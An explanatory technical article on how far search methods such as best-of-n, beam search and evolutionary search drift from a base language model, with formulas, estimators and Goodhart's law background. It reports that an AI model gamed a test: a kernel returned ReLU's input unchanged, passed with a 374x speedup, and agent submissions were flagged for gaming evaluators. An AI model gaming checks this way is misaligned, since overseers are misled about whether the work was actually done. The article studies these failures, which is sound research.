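# Measuring how far search moves a language model's outputs from its base model

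## Search with a language model, and the failures that make drift matter

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a list of probabilities. The same prompt therefore gives different answers, some better than others. Search procedures use this variation by drawing many outputs from one model, scoring them automatically, and returning or building on the highest-scoring ones. Engineers use them to speed up code, and mathematicians use them to find new constructions.

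Drift is the difference between what a search returns and what the base model would produce without the search. Here, "base model" means the language model with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. Drift matters because a score seldom captures everything its designer wanted, so a search can return outputs that score high but are useless or harmful. There is a settled way to measure drift only for the simplest kind of search.

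### One task, several kinds of search

KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 programming problems, provides a convenient task. Each problem is to write a GPU kernel (a low-level program for graphics hardware) that computes the same thing as a given operation in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, but faster. One of the operations is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An automatic checker runs the kernel on random inputs, compares its results with PyTorch's and measures its speed. The score is the speedup, and only kernels that pass the comparison count.

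Plain sampling calls the model once and doesn't score the output. Best-of-n sends the same prompt n times and keeps the output with the highest score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, did this with n = 5 for seven leading models, keeping the fastest correct kernel for each problem. The five draws are independent, and the score is used only after all five kernels are complete.

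In a sequential search, later samples depend on the scores of earlier ones. The mildest version is blockwise best-of-n. The model writes n candidates for the next block of text, say ten lines of the kernel, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from the original prompt plus the blocks chosen so far. Half a kernel does not compile, so the checker cannot time it. Searches of this type therefore need a scorer for unfinished work, usually a process reward model, which is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained one for mathematics problems by running the base model onward from each step and estimating how often it reached the right answer, so a step's score predicts the base model's own success from that point.

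Beam search develops several unfinished texts at once. In Snell and colleagues' procedure, with sixteen candidates and a width of four, the model writes sixteen first steps and the process reward model scores them. The search keeps the top four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes sixteen again. This repeats until the solutions are complete or forty rounds have passed. In lookahead search, the model also writes up to k steps beyond the current one, and the search uses the score at the end of those steps to decide whether to keep the current step. Lookahead search takes k + 1 times as much computation and is a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration.

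Tree search can also work on whole programs, which avoids the problem with half-written kernels. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark for coding agents (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), each node of the tree is a complete codebase, and the root is starter code with empty functions. A search method named AIDE picks the most promising node and has the agent draft, debug or improve the code, which creates a child node that is scored by tests. The agent sees the path from the root to the chosen node but not the sibling branches. Two simpler methods follow a single chain of revisions, with one returning the last program and the other returning the best-scoring program.

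Evolutionary search keeps a pool of programs instead of a tree. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). In each iteration, a controller samples a parent program and a few others from a database, puts them and their scores in a prompt, and asks the model for an edit. It applies the edit to the parent, runs the resulting child through the evaluator, and stores the child with its score. One sample prompt contains an earlier image classifier with an accuracy of 0.796, the current one at 0.862, and a request for a new idea. Selection affects both which programs the model is given and which ones the database keeps. Better-scoring programs go back to the model as material for the next generation, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The database ranks programs by measures such as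 score or diversity and deletes some when it is full, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar scheme to GPU kernels at NVIDIA. Several agents worked independently in each round, and the next cohort could start from any valid kernel produced earlier. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced that the company now sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers.

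These procedures differ in what the prompt contains, and this difference causes most of the later problems. In best-of-n, blockwise and beam search, the model only continues its own text from the original prompt. In evolutionary search and tree search over programs, selected earlier work is added to the prompt, so the model samples from a different distribution at every step. The changes behind one of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication results took fifteen mutations. Each edit may be quite ordinary given its prompt, but we can't infer from this how likely the base model would have been to write the final program in one go.

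### The probability of a whole text

The base model's probability for a complete text y, given a prompt x, is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, multiplying them gives the text a probability of 0.01. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a model with a fixed vocabulary and no hard exclusions gives every allowed finite text some positive probability, though a text can be possible and still be too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens count as hard exclusions.

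Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability. For the four-token text, it is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which removes the effect of length. Here it is e^(4.6/4) = 3.2, equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step.

The density ratio is the probability that a search returns a particular output, divided by the probability that the base model produces it. If a search returns the four-token text 20% of the time and the base model produces it 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20.

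KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over everything the search returns. With s(y) for the search's probability of returning y:

KL(search ‖ base) = Σ s(y) ln [ s(y) / p(y | x) ]

In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI uses this divergence to measure how much optimization a procedure has done, and gives an example that can be checked by hand. Suppose a search samples kernels until one passes a test that one in fifty base samples passes. Each passing kernel becomes fifty times as likely as under the base model, and the search never returns a failing one, so the divergence is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats.

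Surprisal and KL divergence can differ widely on the same output. A kernel of 300 tokens with a perplexity of 1.5 has a surprisal of about 122 nats, whether the model wrote it on the first attempt or a search found it. The search in the previous paragraph moved the odds by 3.9 nats. For best-of-n, a short formula bounds the KL divergence using only n. No such formula covers beam, tree or evolutionary search, because s(y) for these methods is a sum over every route the search could have taken to y.

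### When a high score is the wrong outcome

The score, or proxy, is the measurable quantity that the search maximizes. True quality is what the designer wanted, and experiments need a trusted stand-in for it. Zhao and colleagues use a second set of tests that the coding agent never sees. For a database program, the visible tests try each kind of query separately, and the hidden tests combine them as a real user would. Any such stand-in is imperfect, so Wahi asks studies to state what their independent evaluation measures.

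The ReLU problem shows how a kernel can pass the checker without doing the required computation. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a kernel that returns its input unchanged whenever the input has the shape used in the test. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and the checker drew its inputs from the range between 0 and 1, so the unchanged input was the correct output. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues exposed such shortcuts by rerunning the kernels on altered inputs, and flipping the signs caught most of them.

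This is a goal specification failure, in which a high score comes from an outcome the designer did not want. It also occurs in sequential searches. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on the use of AI in computer systems research, warns of generated programs that hard-code their behavior to a narrow workload or exploit loopholes in the evaluator. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for gaming the evaluation.

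An older literature gives reasons to expect more of this as search gets stronger. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *edge instantiation*, for most goals anyone might write down, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks bizarre to the person who wrote the goal. This happens because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push unconstrained aspects to extreme values. A system that maximizes the number of smiling faces makes each face as tiny as possible. One that must fill a cauldron may flood the workshop, and limiting the score does not clearly help, since the system can still keep adding precautions to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments about far more capable agents, but the ReLU kernel is a small example of the same problem, since the test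 left out negative numbers and the fastest program spends no time on them.

Goodhart's law covers the wider set of cases in which a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, two of which arise from selection alone.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imprecise score. Let the score be true quality plus random noise, M = G + ε. Picking the output with the highest M favors both high quality and high noise. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance, an output that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2. A high score overstates quality, but a higher score still means a better output on average, and Scott Garrabrant calls this form by far the most benign in his earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. However, *On Goodhart's law,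 with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds that when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. Height correlates with basketball skill across the ordinary range, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a mathematical version, which uses best-of-n. The proxy and the goal are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a large ball are feasible. Best-of-n draws n points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, a larger n improves both quantities. With enough draws, the boundary of the ball determines the result instead of the correlation,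 so the chosen point lies near where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal has fallen back to its average.

The other two forms involve more than selection. In causal Goodhart, raising the score does not improve quality because something else linked the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which also measured gaps between score and quality, gives the example of a scorer that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

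### Effort, distance and extremity

A designer would like to detect an outcome's extremity, meaning how far it lies in the region where score and true quality no longer agree. *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers the hopeful rule of thumb that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. If so, any good measure of atypicality would also serve as a warning.

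The length of a search is the easiest thing to record, but David Manheim argues in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that it shows very little. A long search reflects the problem, and perhaps an inefficient method, but does not by itself indicate an extreme result. It would only if every search drew points at random, and a method that follows local improvements can reach a narrow peak after few evaluations. Manheim suggests watching for proxy values far above those in most of the space, or for inputs of unbounded size. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) adds to the doubt about measuring effort, reporting that an evolutionary run takes tens of thousands of model calls, yet independent sampling can often match it with a fraction of the tokens.

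The ReLU kernel poses the opposite problem for the hopeful rule. Zhang and colleagues drew only five samples per problem, without feedback between them, so a kernel with an absurd speedup and no real computation was probably not rare for that model. Wahi makes the general point that a small shift can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already easy to reach, while a large shift can lead to outputs that the evaluator still scores accurately.

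There are five views on which measurable quantity, if any, shows how far a search has gone toward such outcomes. The first defines drift as a divergence between the distribution of the search's outputs and that of the base model's. The second considers only the output in hand and measures how improbable it is under the base model. The third, which is more practical, counts the independent base samples that would have been needed to match what the search found. On the fourth view, none of these probabilities matters, only the gap between score and true quality. The fifth defines drift as a change of strategy, as when a kernel stops computing ReLU and starts recognizing the test.

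## Best-of-n, the case where drift can be calculated

Best-of-n is simple enough that its drift, measured as KL divergence, can be calculated from n alone, without the model's probabilities or the scores. But the calculation rests on assumptions that researchers left unstated for some years, and its result is less exact than they thought.

### From uniform draws to a formula

Every output the base model could write for a prompt can be represented as a segment of a line from 0 to 1. Each segment is as long as the output's base probability, and the segments are ordered by score, lowest on the left. Sampling from the base model is then the same as picking a point uniformly at random and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the output at the rightmost one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues,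 2025) derives the distribution of best-of-n outputs this way.

Because the draws are independent, all n points fall to the left of a position t with probability tⁿ. The rightmost point therefore lands in a stretch from a to b with probability

bⁿ − aⁿ

Best-of-n returns a given output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, where a is the chance that a base sample scores lower than that output, and b is a plus the output's own base probability. Suppose a model can write only three kernels: a broken one (60% of samples), a slow one (30%) and a fast one (10%). Best-of-4 returns the broken kernel with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13, the slow one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.53, and the fast one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.52 nats.

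A real model can write an enormous number of texts, so most stretches are extremely thin. For a thin stretch at position v, the density ratio is close to n vⁿ⁻¹, the slope of tⁿ at that point. Averaging its logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ ln(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n returns something from roughly the top 1/n of the base distribution, as OpenAI notes. If it always did so, the KL divergence would be exactly ln n. But the winner of best-of-100 comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time, and these misses account for the subtracted term, (n − 1)/n, which is always less than one nat.

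| n | ln n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Winner's average position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.9990 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 0.99998 |

Taking ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 nats. The last row comes from a comparison with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its scores. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could usually train to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to go as far. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 5.2 nats for best-of-512 and up to 19 nats for reinforcement learning, with the same starting model and scorer.

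The formula does not depend on what the score measures. If the scorer assigned each possible text a fixed random number, best-of-100 would still move 3.6 nats from the base model, because it would favor texts with high numbers. Yet a reader could not tell its outputs from ordinary samples.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the formula's results as the actual divergences of its best-of-n searches, and several later papers do the same. OpenAI called the formula exact provided the distribution has no point masses, meaning no single output has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because any text they can write has a positive probability. Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound on the actual divergence for every prompt and every n.

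The excess comes from treating the line as continuous. Within each stretch, the rightmost of n points is more likely to land near the right end than the left, and the integral includes this skew in the drift. But the whole stretch belongs to one output, so where the point lands within it doesn't affect what the search returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound another way, using the data processing inequality, a theorem that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

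Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that has two outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and a score that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ)

where h is the binary entropy, h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). For n = 4 this is 0.46 nats, against 0.64 from the formula. As n grows, the entropy term vanishes and the divergence approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 without ever exceeding it. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats, although the search has done nothing more than turn a 50% chance into near certainty.

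The formula also overstates the divergence whenever the top-scoring output is reasonably likely. If that output has base probability ε, the search returns it almost every time once n is well above 1/ε. The true divergence then approaches ln(1/ε), while the formula's value keeps growing with n, so the gap between them has no upper limit.

The formula is accurate when every output is unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and δ = one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats on a total of 3.62. The accuracy depends on how often the same text turns up twice among the n draws, which may almost never happen for programs of several hundred tokens but is very common for short answers. In tests with Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for the prompt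 "What is the capital of France?"

Tied scores cause the same problem, even when the texts are so long that the model never writes the same one twice. The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that every output has a different score, whereas Mroueh's also covers ties. Suppose again that one kernel in fifty passes the test, and that best-of-n chooses at random among the kernels that pass. The search then changes the probability of passing, but not the relative odds of any two passing kernels. For any n, the divergence therefore cannot exceed ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats, the same as for sampling until a kernel passes, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

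### Estimating the true divergence

Beirami and colleagues also offer an estimator that corrects for likely outputs. It has to observe one thing beyond n, the base model's probability for the output that the search returned. Call this ε, and let q = (1 − ε)ⁿ be the chance that n draws all miss that output. The estimate is

q [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/ε]

The first part applies the continuous calculation to everything left of the returned output, and the second treats that output as a single block at the right end of the line. If the output is very unlikely, q is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the old formula. If n is far above 1/ε, q is close to 0 and the estimate becomes ln(1/ε), the correct value. In the two-output example with n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, which is closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's 0.64.

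Engineers can compute ε from the token probabilities of the returned text, without the discarded samples, but only if the interface exposes those probabilities. They need to average the estimate over several runs, because a single run can mislead when the search sometimes returns a common output and sometimes a rare one. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases, but they give no proof. They prove the same lower bound for a simpler estimator, ln[(1 − q)/ε], which is too high by nearly one nat when the outputs are unlikely.

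Neither estimator helps with ties, since a long kernel has a tiny ε whether or not its score is unique. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a method that uses the scores instead. It covers soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. As the odds get steeper, this approaches ordinary best-of-n. The paper's upper estimate is ln n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, averaged over many batches of samples. If 20 out of 1,000 kernels pass a pass/fail test and the search picks among them evenly, a batch contributes ln 1,000 − ln 20 ≈ 3.9 nats, which is the right answer for the example above. When all the scores differ, ordinary best-of-n puts all the probability on one output, so the entropy is zero and the estimate is ln n, a looser bound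 than the old formula gives.

Phan and colleagues add a lower estimate, which compares the returned output with fresh batches of base samples to see how often it would have won. This takes many more samples but no token probabilities, so it would work with a model whose probabilities are hidden.

### No output becomes more than n times as likely

KL divergence is an average, and an average could conceal a huge increase for a few outputs. Best-of-n does not allow one. The search can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The exact distribution leads to the same limit:

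bⁿ − aⁿ = (b − a)(bⁿ⁻¹ + bⁿ⁻²a + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

The first factor is the base probability, and the second is a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so best-of-n can raise an output's probability at most n-fold. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) splits the second factor into a penalty for low-scoring outputs and a correction for repeated ones that lies between 1 and n. A kernel that the base model writes once in a million samples will come out of best-of-100 at most once in ten thousand runs, however high its score. How much this limit protects against harmful outputs depends on how often the base model produces them.

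The limit applies only to increases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, confirm that for continuous scores the density ratio is n vⁿ⁻¹, where v is the share of base samples that score no higher than the output. In best-of-100, the ratio is above 1 only for about the top 4.5% of outputs. All other outputs become rarer, and those with a median score do so by a factor of more than 10²⁷. Best-of-n is therefore far more effective at removing poor outputs than at promoting unusual ones.

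Mroueh's bounds connect the n-fold limit with the KL formula. They cover the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that gives more weight to the largest density ratios as α rises:

D_α ≤ ln[nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1)] / (α − 1)

For n = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats as α approaches 1, where the Rényi divergence equals KL divergence. It rises to 3.9 nats at α = 2 and approaches ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, the logarithm of the n-fold limit, as α grows. The bound is therefore within about one nat of the KL bound even for the measures most sensitive to rare outputs.

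### Where sequential searches break the calculation

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines best-of-n, and the derivation uses every part of that definition. Because the prompt is fixed, all possible outputs can be placed on a single line, each occupying a stretch whose length never changes. The samples are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied to give tⁿ. The rightmost point determines the result because there is only one selection, made after all the outputs are complete.

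Repeated selection is equivalent to a single, larger best-of-n if each round compares complete, independent outputs. For example, running best-of-10 ten times and keeping the best of the ten winners is the same as running best-of-100. Sessa and colleagues use this property to train models in stages. The equivalence no longer holds when the model writes more text after a selection.

Blockwise best-of-n differs from ordinary best-of-n only in that it selects repeatedly, with the model continuing from each winning block. The best-of-n calculation still holds within each block, so Beirami and colleagues can bound the total drift by the best-of-n formula times the expected number of blocks. The exact distribution for ordinary best-of-n no longer applies to complete texts, because a block's score may not match the score of the finished text.

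Beam search and lookahead search keep the prompt fixed, but they also produce candidates that are not independent. After the first round, groups of candidates continue from the same parent, so a good or bad opening affects the whole group. Sixteen finished solutions from a beam may share most of their steps, so they do not count as sixteen independent points on the line.

Tree search over whole programs and evolutionary search break all three conditions, since each selection also changes the prompt. Even a chain of revisions that makes only one selection, by returning its best-scoring program at the end, lacks independence and a fixed prompt. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of the outputs. A program that was a one-in-a-billion output for the original task may be a one-in-ten output when the prompt already contains a near-complete version of it. The n-fold limit then fails too,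 because it multiplies the number of draws by the program's probability under the original prompt, and the draws no longer come from that prompt.

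## The view that drift is a distance between distributions

The first view defines drift as KL divergence for every kind of search, including those that the best-of-n formula does not cover. Drift then always has an exact value once the base model's prompt is fixed, but finding that value is difficult and becomes harder as searches grow more elaborate.

### The case for KL divergence

Measuring KL divergence requires only the two distributions. It doesn't require knowing what the designer really wanted or holding back a second set of tests, so it applies even to problems where no one can judge true quality. Beirami and colleagues write that a small divergence implies that the search has largely preserved the base model's abilities. They suggest that compliance teams could use a bound on the divergence as a guarantee that a system stays close to a model they already consider safe.

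KL divergence also adds up over steps. If a search builds a text in stages, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each stage, averaged over the partial texts the search produces. Two stages of 3 nats each make 6 nats. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, does not add up this way. It also cannot exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes large shifts from much larger ones.

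Within a single method, the score follows the divergence closely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that score gains in earlier experiments with best-of-n and reinforcement learning were proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and that later theory showed that gains can grow no faster than this. If the scores of base samples are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no search can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 KL). A divergence of two nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and eight nats allows at most four. Divergence is less dependable for comparing methods, since two methods can differ in true quality at the same divergence.

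For any given divergence there is a best possible average score. The distribution that reaches it is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score:

p(y | x) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here r is the score, a smaller λ means stronger selection, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A search that scores lower at the same divergence has drifted further than necessary for that score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible outputs, of probability 75%, 20% and 5%, in which ordinary best-of-n falls short of this optimum until n reaches about 50.

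KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from the base model in the usual direction, which averages over the search's outputs. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead gives n − 1 − ln n = 94.4 nats in the continuous calculation, because the search almost never returns the mediocre texts that the base model mostly writes. The usual direction gives little weight to outputs that a search stops producing. For example, discarding the worse half of all outputs gives a divergence of only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats.

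### Blockwise search: one bound per block

Additivity is most useful for blockwise best-of-n. In symbols, the bound that Beirami and colleagues prove for it is

KL(search ‖ base) ≤ E[⌈L/B⌉] × [ln n − (n − 1)/n]

L is the length of the returned text in tokens, B is the length of a block, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so the first factor is the expected number of blocks. The expectation is over the search's own outputs, so a scorer that favors long answers raises the bound.

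The proof works one block at a time. Given the text so far, choosing the next block is ordinary best-of-n, so the formula bounds that block's divergence. If the text continues, the same argument applies to the rest. The contributions add because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

Suppose a kernel takes 16 blocks and the search draws four candidates for each. Each block adds at most 0.636 nats, so the total is at most 10.2 nats. The formula for ordinary best-of-n gives this value when n is about 72,000, but the blockwise search writes only 64 blocks, as many tokens as four complete kernels. The density ratio for each block is at most four. The limit for a complete kernel is therefore 4¹⁶, or 4.3 billion, compared with four for best-of-4 on whole kernels.

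The 10.2 nats are an upper bound, and the true drift may be far lower. The best-of-n formula overstates drift when individual outputs are likely or scores tie, and both are more common with short blocks. In code, the next lines are often easy to predict from the context. If the base model writes the standard import lines 90% of the time and the scorer prefers them to the only alternative, best-of-4 adds 0.10 nats for that block instead of the formula's 0.64. If the scorer gives every possible candidate the same score, the choice is random and the block adds nothing. Beirami and colleagues propose estimating drift by multiplying the formula by the number of blocks, but an engineer can get a tighter figure by applying the best-of-n estimators to each block and adding the results.

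The additional drift can bring a higher score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies an idealized case in which a text consists of independent parts and its score is the average of theirs. Tilting each part then gives the same score and divergence as tilting the whole text, but best-of-n on whole texts becomes inefficient as they get longer, because averages over many parts differ little from one another. With 16 parts and normally distributed scores, taking the best of four for each part raises the average four times as much as taking the best of four whole texts. The paper acknowledges that real text has no independent parts, but Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise search generally reaches similar trade-offs between score and divergence with n a tenth as large.

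### Beam and tree search: too many histories

Calculating a KL divergence directly requires s(y), the probability that the search returns the text y. The beam search of Snell and colleagues returns y only if each of its steps ranks among the top four of sixteen candidates. Whether a step ranks that high depends on the other fifteen candidates, so s(y) is a sum over every set of competing candidates that would still lead the search to return y. Even if each step had only ten possible wordings, there would be 10¹⁶ ways to fill the sixteen places in the first round.

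The sum does not reduce to a short expression like bⁿ − aⁿ because the competitors are not independent. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* with a related family of searches, where the distribution of the returned text is intractable because it involves all possible sets of samples.

The argument behind the n-fold limit still gives a crude upper limit. The expected number of copies of a given first step is sixteen times its base probability, and every surviving copy gets four continuations. After T rounds the density ratio is therefore at most 16 × 4^(T−1), whose logarithm is 23.6 nats for 16 rounds. This argument doesn't use the scores, so it gives little indication of how far below that limit the drift lies.

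### What sampling can and cannot establish

When s(y) is available, the Monte Carlo estimate of the KL divergence is the mean of ln[s(y)/p(y | x)] over M outputs drawn from the search. This estimate is correct on average, and its variance is that of the log ratio divided by M. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the estimate can be negative, although a KL divergence never is.

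The plain estimator of KL divergence adds up the log ratio of each sampled token's probabilities under the two distributions. The Rao–Blackwell estimator, named after a theorem in statistics, instead calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text, then sums over positions. This removes one source of randomness, so its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. Its estimate is also never negative. It needs the probability of every possible next token under both distributions, so an interface that reports only the chosen token's probability is not enough.

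Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive movie reviews. Both gave a divergence of 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 0.11 for Rao–Blackwell. A popular alternative adds the term p(y | x)/s(y) − 1, which is zero on average and keeps the estimate from going negative. It did much worse, giving 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. A few texts that were much more likely before training than after can dominate the added term.

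Search would make that problem worse. In best-of-100, most of the term's average comes from texts that the search almost never returns. A sample of a thousand runs would typically miss them and give an estimate of about 2.7 nats instead of 3.6.

All of these estimators need s(y) or the next-token probabilities behind it. A model trained by reinforcement learning provides these probabilities, but beam search does not, because its next token depends on the candidates it discarded as well as on the text so far. This leaves only the outputs as evidence of drift. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distributions, N base samples cannot certify a KL divergence above ln N, even for someone who knows the search's distribution completely.

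Their proof uses a hypothetical second base model that matches the real one, except that with probability 1/N it draws from the search's distribution. The search is at most ln N nats from this second model. In at least a quarter of cases, N samples from the second model include no draws from the search's distribution, so nothing distinguishes them from samples of the real one. A lower bound that is reliable for both models must therefore stay below ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit for the case where both distributions can only be sampled, as when a provider hides its model's probabilities. Certifying a drift of 10 nats would then take at least 22,000 samples.

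KL divergence equals the average surprisal of the search's outputs minus the search's entropy, which measures in nats how unpredictable those outputs are. An engineer who can see the base model's probabilities can easily estimate the average surprisal, but not the entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that one cannot certify an entropy much above 2 ln N by counting repeats among N samples. Suppose a search returns a hundred different kernels with an average surprisal of 122 nats. A search that picked uniformly from a fixed pool of 400,000 kernels would most likely also return a hundred different ones, but its entropy would be only 13 nats. The engineer therefore cannot use the sample to rule out a drift of 109 nats, even if the true figure is 4.

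An upper bound on the entropy is easier to get. One can train a second language model on the search's outputs and measure its average surprisal on new ones. Apart from sampling error, this average cannot be lower than the search's entropy. If the second model averages 110 nats on kernels for which the base model averages 122, the search has drifted by at least about 12 nats. Sampling can therefore show that a search has drifted far, but rarely that it has stayed close.

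### Searches that aim at a known distribution

The problem becomes easier if the search is designed to sample from a distribution that can be written down. Sequential Monte Carlo resembles beam search but selects texts at random. It keeps K unfinished texts, weights each one, and redraws K texts with replacement in proportion to the weights, so promising texts multiply and poor ones tend to disappear. The target distribution is p(y | x) φ(y)/Z, where φ is larger for texts with the desired property. For example, φ can be an exponential of the score, or 1 for a kernel that passes a test and 0 for one that fails. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train "twist functions" to predict φ from unfinished text, much as a process reward model predicts success.

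With a known target, the drift splits into three parts:

KL(search ‖ base) = KL(search ‖ target) + E[ln φ(y)] − ln Z

The middle term is an average over the search's outputs, which anyone running the search can compute. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on ln Z. Averaging the weights at each step of an ordinary run and multiplying the averages gives an estimate of Z whose logarithm is, on average, too low. They get an estimate that is too high by including one exact sample from the target among the K texts and keeping it through every redraw. The gap between the two bounds also limits the distance from search to target, so all three parts, and hence the drift, are bounded on both sides. For a pass/fail test, the target's own drift is −ln Z, which is again ln 50 if one base sample in fifty passes.

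In one test, the base model was a small one trained on simple stories, and the target was stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model could need hundreds of thousands of samples to produce one, which implies that the target was 12 to 14 nats away. Reweighting complete stories generally failed because none of the sampled stories qualified. Sequential Monte Carlo brought the two bounds together once K was large enough. It needed a far smaller K when the twist functions also guided the choice of tokens.

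The weak point is the upper bound on ln Z, because it needs an exact sample from the target. In this test, that sample came from running the base model until a story qualified. A sample can't be obtained this way for a program that the base model would not write in any feasible number of attempts. The lower bound on ln Z is still available in that case, and it can still put an upper limit on the target's drift.

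These results do not carry over to ordinary beam search, which always keeps the top-scoring texts. Even with perfect twist functions, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues note, always taking the highest-scoring option does not produce samples from the target. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, nevertheless treat beam search as an approximation to a tilted distribution and bound the error from ignoring future rewards. For a text of T tokens in blocks of B, the total variation is at most

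(r_max/α) × T(T − B)/(2B)

where r_max is the largest reward per token and α, like λ above, controls the strength of selection. For 300 tokens in blocks of ten, this is 4,350 times r_max/α. Since total variation never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only for minute rewards. It also describes sampling in proportion to the scores, whereas their algorithm keeps the best beams.

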